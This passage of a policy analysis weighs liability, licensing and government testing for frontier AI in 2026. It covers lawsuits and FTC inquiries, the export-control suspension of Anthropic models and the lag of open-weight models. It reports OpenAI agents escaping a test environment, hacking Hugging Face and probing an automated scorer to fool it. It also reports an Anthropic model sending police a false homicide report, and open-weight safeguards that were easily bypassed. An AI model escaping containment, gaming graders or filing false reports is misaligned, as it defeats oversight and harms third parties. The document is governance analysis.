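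IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could find many more violations by counting misleading statements separately, but none of the penalties would go to Hugging Face, and the order and the profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI.

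The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, made public its own inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and METR on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

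FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that end in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also thinks, based on the logs, that the AI systems were following instructions and not acting by themselves. OpenAI disagrees, describing dangerous actions "that no human directed". A company could be negligent in either case, since it can be careless in giving an instruction or in failing to contain an agent that exceeds it. The FTC's limited powers are a bigger obstacle. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, although it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

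### The four conditions at the frontier

The best argument that developers know more than regulators is that developers have the models, the training records and the staff who built them. No agency could have warned OpenAI about the software flaw its agents used to escape, because nobody outside knew of it. But OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing either. Forlini reports that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened, and it later conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Its first statement also said the agents were looking for the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

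This is evidence that outsiders can find things a developer has missed, although METR and Redwood could do so only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. Researchers could measure whether developers or outside testers know more by asking both to predict how a new model will behave, scoring the predictions, and counting how many incidents each group detects first.

Whether a company can pay is partly easier to measure, because its accounts and insurance policies show what it has. The larger developers could pay for almost any accident on the scale of the break-in. But no one can measure the largest loss a future model might cause, and even a very rich developer could pay only a fraction of a trillion-dollar disaster. Someone who thinks such disasters are nearly impossible can reasonably regard this condition as favouring liability, but anyone who gives them even a small chance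 has a strong reason to want rules as well.

Frontier developers might seem unlikely to escape lawsuits, because they are few and famous, and state officials can sue when private victims don't. Axios quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, as suggesting that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general".

The break-in shows how a developer could still escape liability. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible, so it had nobody to sue until OpenAI came forward. Reconstructing the attack also took expertise. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead, which a small hospital might not have been able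 to do.

Other incidents may do too little damage to any one victim to justify a suit. According to Infobae, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July. The report wasted public time and could have been dangerous, but a city would struggle to recover much in damages.

California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. Many of the rest may have harmed nobody outside the company, but anyone they did harm may not know whom to sue. A compulsory incident register would let researchers calculate what share of harmful incidents led to a claim. It would also make claims more likely, so this fairly light rule could make liability work better.

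Liability may cost less to run than checks before harm, since a regulator would have to check every frontier model, including the harmless ones. Suppose the regulator and the developers together spent $400 million a year on checks. That would pay for eight large AI lawsuits a year if each cost the two sides a combined $50 million. The checks would still be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.04 percentage points, because $400 million is 0.04 per cent of a trillion dollars. There are also few frontier developers to oversee, and investigating them after harm isn't cheap. California, the FTC and private claimants are now asking many of the same questions about overlapping events. Agency budgets, compliance costs and legal fees would be easy to measure, but the value of models that checks delay would be much harder to measure.

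For an accident the size of the break-in, OpenAI's ability to pay favours liability, while the small number of developers makes regulation affordable. The case for liability turned out to be weakest on whether the victim would sue. Shavell's theory allows for victims who don't sue, but the usual worry about AI lawsuits is that victims can't prove their case. Hugging Face knows who attacked it and has a published admission, yet it seems to have chosen not to go to court.

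### What liability did to implants and hospitals

Few studies can yet show how liability affects AI companies, so the best evidence comes from medicine. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) studies a wave of American lawsuits over medical implants around 1990. Patients whose jaw implants had failed couldn't recover much from the bankrupt manufacturer, Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Silicone breast implants led to a similar wave of suits. Several large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants.

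Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits. This controls for anything that affected medical invention in general, such as research funding. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials did not change significantly, so the lawsuits damaged innovation among their customers. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting material suppliers from many of these claims.

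The result applies most directly to companies that supply AI developers but earn little from any one risky use. A cloud provider might refuse to host a small firm's medical AI if a single injury could cost it more than the contract was worth. Axios notes that responsibility for an agent could fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that adapted it or the user. A frontier developer differs from DuPont because AI is its main business, so it can't simply stop selling to AI users. It might still withdraw from medicine, security testing or other fields where mistakes are expensive. Legislators could avoid much of the problem by making frontier developers liable but not their suppliers, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does.

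A fall in patents also doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Some of the implants that were never developed might have injured people, and Galasso and Luo counted inventions without assessing their safety.

Evidence from medical malpractice suggests that liability can make people safer. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that, between 2003 and 2005, limited damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. They compared hospitals there with hospitals in states that made no such change, using standard measures of avoidable harm such as objects left inside patients after surgery. Patient safety gradually got worse in the five states relative to the others. The decline included kinds of harm that rarely lead to lawsuits, which suggests that hospitals had become less careful generally.

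In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), however, Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no decline in quality after states capped damages. They did find signs that treatment improved where the law began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. If the same is true of AI, the standard courts hold developers to might matter more than the size of the awards.

These findings are most relevant to frequent, moderate harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Hospitals treat so many patients that they and their insurers can see which mistakes lead to claims, and they already know how to prevent many of those mistakes. Developers have no comparable experience of AI agents escaping from tests, and a catastrophe might happen before they gain any.

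OpenAI became more careful after July. It accepted slower research in return for stricter controls, and it says it improved its monitoring. According to California's complaint, another agent escaped from its test environment on 20 September and OpenAI detected it within minutes. But nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from fear of lawsuits, because OpenAI also had its reputation to protect and regulators to satisfy. At that point nobody had won a judgment over the break-in.

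### Slow courts and frequent releases

The best-documented chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before judgment, almost two years after Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* filed suit more quickly than Garcia did, about four months after their son died in April 2025 (Idaho Business Review, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025).

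To follow a case from harm to verdict, we have to look at an older kind of AI. In April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it. In August 2025, more than six years later, a federal jury held Tesla one-third responsible, and the company's share of the damages was about $243 million.

A frontier developer that released a model every three months would release about seven between the death of Garcia's son and the settlement, and 25 in the time it took to get a verdict against Tesla. The OpenAI case is moving faster than either, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in July, and by the end of September OpenAI was already deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

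Delay weakens deterrence. If a company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, paying a $100 million judgment six years and three months after the harm is equivalent to paying about $55 million at the time of the harm, unless the court adds interest. The smaller sum still gives the company a strong reason to be careful.

Developers also have to wait years to learn what courts expect of them. A ruling on the agents that attacked Hugging Face would concern a research model that OpenAI has already shut down, but it could still be useful because the duty to contain and monitor a dangerous model applies to its successors too. A ruling on how one chatbot responded to a suicidal teenager might be harder to apply to a model that works differently.

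Courts can act much faster when a claimant asks for an order to prevent harm instead of damages for past harm. Both California and LASST want orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. If they win, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires and then make sure OpenAI does it, which is much the same job a regulator would have had before July.

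## Whether governments can judge models and be trusted to approve them

A licensing authority would have to decide what safe testing requires for every frontier model, and critics of licensing doubt that it could. They also expect licences to shield the largest companies from competition, and they worry about how officials would use the power to refuse them. Many of these objections date from 2023 and 2024 and are partly out of date. But the worry about official power has become more pressing, because in June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without any licensing law.

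### What a test can show

A crash test works because engineers know roughly how cars crash. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate, and that nobody can foresee everything customers will do with it. An authority could avoid much of this problem by testing only for the abilities a disaster would require, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and not for ordinary uses such as giving tax advice.

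Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model produces a working attack when tested, it is clearly capable of doing so, but if it fails, the tester may only have asked badly. Suppose testers try 500 ways round a model's safeguards and none works. They can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. If users then make a million such attempts, nearly 6,000 could still succeed. An authority that insisted on proof of safety would therefore have to refuse every capable model. It could reasonably require a model to pass specified tests and its developer to monitor it after release, but a licence granted on those terms would give less assurance than people may expect.

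Developers also change their models after release, and a change can add an ability or weaken a safeguard. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before it needs a new licence. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun to let makers describe certain future changes in advance, so that one approval covers both the device and those changes. An AI authority could do the same for routine fixes and require a new review after any training that raised a model's scores on dangerous tasks. The FDA has an easier job, though, because a device that reads scans has only one use.

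In 2024, Guha and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, and they showed that Wikipedia gave pointers similar to a chatbot's. The developers' own test results from 2025, described earlier, have made that doubt harder to defend.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that no state could enforce licences for long. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. They estimated that anyone could train it on 384 chips in two months for less than $1 million. Falcon is now far behind the frontier, where a single model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an authority would still have only a few companies to watch.

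Their underlying point holds, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $440 million today would cost $10 million in seven years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing could delay wider access by a few years at most. Even a few months' delay may be worthwhile against hacking, since defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything like it. The same delay is less useful against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to prepare than a software patch.

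### Whether licences protect large companies

Kapoor and Narayanan also feared that licences would leave a few companies in control of AI. Thousands of products built on one model share its security flaws, and if every employer uses the same AI to screen job applicants, someone rejected by one may be rejected by all. They saw the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

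High costs already limit the number of frontier developers, even without licences. The leading companies could easily afford a licence. If an application cost $20 million, it would take about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, but 10 per cent of the money raised by a challenger with $200 million in funding. A high threshold for requiring a licence would exempt most small companies but not this challenger, which is the kind of company most likely to compete with the leaders.

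Medicine offers some evidence on how approval affects market entry. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 of the 355 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, in which the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. Much of that money pays for research that companies would do anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the burden of approval.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device with those that followed. The first company spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first.

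An AI developer that releases a model every three months would miss two releases during a 7.2-month delay. But the first company to reach a dangerous new ability will usually be one of the leaders, so a slow first review could narrow its lead and help its rivals. Stern also found that the delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that reviews were shorter once the FDA had published clear guidelines. An AI authority could therefore shorten the delay at little expense by publishing its criteria.

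### From the Mythos announcement to the August framework

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, signed agreements on 5 May to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements earlier.

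Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), followed on 2 June. In it, President Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer these models for government testing for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

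Ten days later his administration used export controls to impose a licence requirement. Anthropic received the directive on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could no longer let any foreign national use Mythos 5 or the newly released Fable 5 without an export licence, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened civil and criminal penalties, Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

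Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards, but it considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

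The government then eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 because he was now satisfied with the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick warned that he could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

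OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. The government requested, but did not order, a limited release, so OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to press reporting cited by the Center for American Progress.

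Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials briefed invited companies on 4 August, while other companies had to guess what the framework contained. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

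### The government's case

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the June letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the story, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said CAISI did such assessments. He also said such a letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

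This allowed the government to act quickly, which matters if a model on sale can find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's software. The fear behind the letter was also reasonable. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal argument, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was a public factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

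The government could also point out that it lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Lutnick attributed the final withdrawal to his department's evaluation of the risk the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But he published no evaluation from before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious problem or the problem was never serious.

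### The critics' case

The legal basis looks weak. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, but his order covered every foreign national in the world. He also treated giving access to a model as an export, although the user receives only answers, not the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

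The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, access to the model transfers that part. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is unconvinced. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't count giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

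Critics also ask why the letter went only to Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were in court over the designation. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and argues that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and whether other models pose it too. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the letter. But a government can't easily show that it acted fairly if it keeps its evidence secret.

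The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse the power to approve models. Officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other's. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival that the president's family had invested in. The Center doesn't allege that either has happened, but the public might never find out if one did.

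It also calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. Kessler's testimony supports that description. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight will probably agree to whatever officials request.

Smaller companies have a separate complaint about secrecy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics warn the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company that wasn't in the August briefing has to choose whether to volunteer a model without knowing the terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn the criteria, which companies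 are covered or the reasoning behind any result. Stern's evidence suggests that this secrecy will make approval slower and more expensive for newcomers, as well as less fair.

### What a statute would have changed

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The June process was none of these, because the administration acted as a licensing authority without the protections that a licensing law would provide. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against unchecked discretion than against licensing. The table compares what officials did with what Congress could have required.

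| | June 2026 | A possible licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The order took effect at once and lasted 18 days | Immediate suspension in an emergency, with a deadline for a full decision |
| Notice | None | Advance notice unless the danger is immediate |
| Reasons | A general fear of foreign military intelligence | Written findings under published criteria |
| Evidence | No details for Anthropic in the letter and none for the public | Disclosure to the developer, with secret material going to a judge |
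| Appeal | A customer sued on 23 June, and officials withdrew the controls a week later | Prompt review by a court |
| Even treatment | An order to one company and an informal request to another | The same tests for every model above a threshold |

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, brought the lawsuit and argues that the department exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. A licensing law could give developers a clearer right of appeal.

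On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

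Under such a law, the NSA would have examined Fable 5 before anyone depended on it. It might still have missed the way around the safeguards, so the government would also need the power to suspend models after release. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but an overstretched NSA could approve models simply by failing to act in time, much as the FDA could with drugs before 1962. Officials could also keep using export controls unless Congress barred this, as Anthropic's draft bill tries to do.

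### Constitutional limits on a model licence

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a licensing law could survive in American courts if Congress drafts it carefully and grants the power clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs explicit authority to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find that no agency has this authority over frontier models. A permanent approval system built on export-control law would therefore be open to challenge.

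The First Amendment's protection of speech may also limit licensing. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. They also expect protection for text that people produce with a model's help. If a court decided that requiring a licence to release a model restricted speech, it would normally insist on clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and would require the government to justify any refusal.

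The last of these conflicts with the main argument for licensing, which is that a developer should have to prove its model safe. The authority could still require test results from the developer. But if those results were unclear, the government might have to allow the model's release.

A court might not require these safeguards if it considered the licence neutral about what the model says. Tests for biological weapons instructions are harder to call neutral, because they concern the content of answers. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

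The ordinary procedure for making federal rules is too slow for frontier AI. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. The total can reach seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and a developer that releases a model every three months would release two in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI authority from these steps. But public comment lets small companies and outsiders learn what officials plan and object to it, which they couldn't do with the August framework. Congress could instead let the authority change its tests at once and take comments afterwards.

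A government must normally hold a hearing before it withdraws a licence. The US Supreme Court decided in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable. Courts let officials act before a hearing when the danger is immediate, such as when they seize diseased food. An AI authority with evidence of an imminent attack could probably suspend a model first and hear the developer later.

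The Constitution gives a company less protection against favouritism. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue, but she had to claim that the village had no rational reason to treat her differently. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be very unlikely to win such a claim. Officials could usually point to some difference between two models, so a licensing law would need its own rules on equal treatment.

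### Money, staff and testing record

CAISI, which by October had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the American unit's whole budget would employ 40 people, and the British unit's about 320. Developing one leading model costs at least 20 times the American unit's yearly budget. Britain can afford far more testing, but it has no licensing law under which a model would be refused for testing badly.

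The American unit has also struggled to keep a director. It hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has filled in since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the unit to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the unit's findings, while others hope the connection will bring the unit more influence and money.

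Outsiders can't easily judge how well the unit tests models. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Any assessment it wrote of Mythos and Fable isn't public either.

The unit did help publish guidance in October, with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and should be able to cut an agent off quickly. The advice is sensible and suggests that officials understand the problem, but it doesn't show that they can find a dangerous ability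 that a developer has missed.

The NSA has far more money and expertise in hacking, which is one reason to give it the leading role. But the tests in the executive order cover only hacking, so they would not detect a model that could help make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing funds and does not specify clearly which agencies should do some of the technical work.

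Congress could fairly easily fund the American unit by letting it charge developers, as it has let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews since 1992. The median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who think the FDA may have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence. If eight frontier developers each paid $10 million a year, the American unit could match the British budget, but it would face the same threat to its independence as the industry-funded regulator discussed earlier.

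For now the administration is leaving much of the checking to the companies. On 3 December it met the six that had signed the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Gottheimer argued in November that outside testers can help developers but can't replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

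## Open-weight models and developers abroad

Government reviews and outside tests are most useful while a developer still controls its model. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people have copies and can pass them on, so nobody can recall the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, the developer can no longer watch for abuse, shut out a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards.

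Publishing a model's weights also leaves less evidence of misuse. If the intruder in the shipping example had used a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer would have no account or record of requests on its servers. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. The shipping firms might never learn which model the intruder used, let alone who the intruder was.

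### What each form of governance can still do

A licensing authority has its full powers only until a model's weights are published. Before then, it could let a developer sell access to the model but forbid it to publish the weights, which is milder than banning the model. Afterwards, it could fine the developer or stop it from training a successor, but neither would affect copies already downloaded. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit, since a developer can delete the file from its own website but not from other people's computers. Open models therefore need a check before release more than closed ones do. Yet according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover them so far.

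Liability can still influence the decision to publish, because the publisher is usually easy to identify even when the user isn't. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers responsible for released weights for five years. A developer that expected to pay for misuse would have a strong reason to sell access instead, since it could limit its losses by closing accounts. But victims would have to prove which model the attacker used, and without the developer's records they might have to rely on what investigators found on the attacker's machine.

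The members of a commons could vote on whether to publish a model's weights. If they published them, outsiders would have the same weights as members, and expelling a member would no longer take away that member's access to the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Rules for closed models can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals only until an open model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models on a common scale over time. For a given open model, he finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo,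 the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps, especially for hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks general ability in *Open-weight models*, and its researcher Barry covers hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests by CAISI, the US government's testing unit.

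| Measure | Date in 2026 | Open model and its maker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI (China) | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | December | Ergo, Amazon (United States) | 177 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May | Average for the best open models since January | 4 months |
| General ability, tested by CAISI (The Decoder) | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek (China) | 8 months |
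| Hacking (AISI) | July | GLM-5.2, Z.ai (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October | GLM-5.3, Z.ai (China) | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and found that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that public questions leak into training data.

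The trend is also disputed. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while CAISI reported that Chinese models were falling further behind American ones. The Decoder notes that another Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap. All these figures compare publicly available models. Closed developers may reach the same scores earlier with models they haven't released, so an authority that examined models in training might have more warning than the table suggests.

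### What a few months are worth

When Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it gave trusted defenders time to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities. Five months later, anyone could download a model that was also strong at building complete attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The defenders also had to get the flaws fixed, and publishing a fix can alert attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

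The gap also affects which precautions are worth their cost. In the shipping example, screening accounts costs $30 million and prevents $40 million of expected damage. Suppose the damage is spread evenly over a year, and every intruder switches to an open model as soon as an equally capable one appears. With a gap of 93 days, the screening prevents only about $10 million of damage. The gap would have to be nine months for the screening to cover its cost. In practice, many intruders would lack the skill or equipment to switch, so the screening would stay useful for longer.

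A shorter gap also weakens lawsuits against closed developers, because a developer can argue sooner that the intruder would have got the same help from an open model.

The gap between the release of a closed model and an open equivalent limits how long a licensing review can usefully take. Suppose a licensing authority held back a closed model for 7.2 months, the extra time that the first medical device of a new type spent in review. If an open equivalent appeared 93 days after the closed model's planned release, anyone, including criminals, could download it about four months before the closed model went on sale. This assumes that the delay doesn't affect how fast open developers progress. If they train partly on the answers of closed models, holding back a closed model would slow them down too.

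### Whether open release adds risk

The harm that open release adds depends on what people could do without it. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a statement by 18 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, calls this added harm the marginal risk and suggests comparing a model with what is already available, such as search engine results. In 2024, Bateman, Baer and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should have kept closed. Sayash Kapoor and others (2024), cited by Garrido-Merchán, argued that there was little evidence of added risk for the most commonly cited kinds of misuse.

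The evidence is now stronger for hacking. The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model. Fasano and colleagues got round the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

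That comparison matters for marginal risk because it suggests that criminals can get help from GLM-5.3 that a closed model of similar ability would refuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result, but AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Open models were also cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

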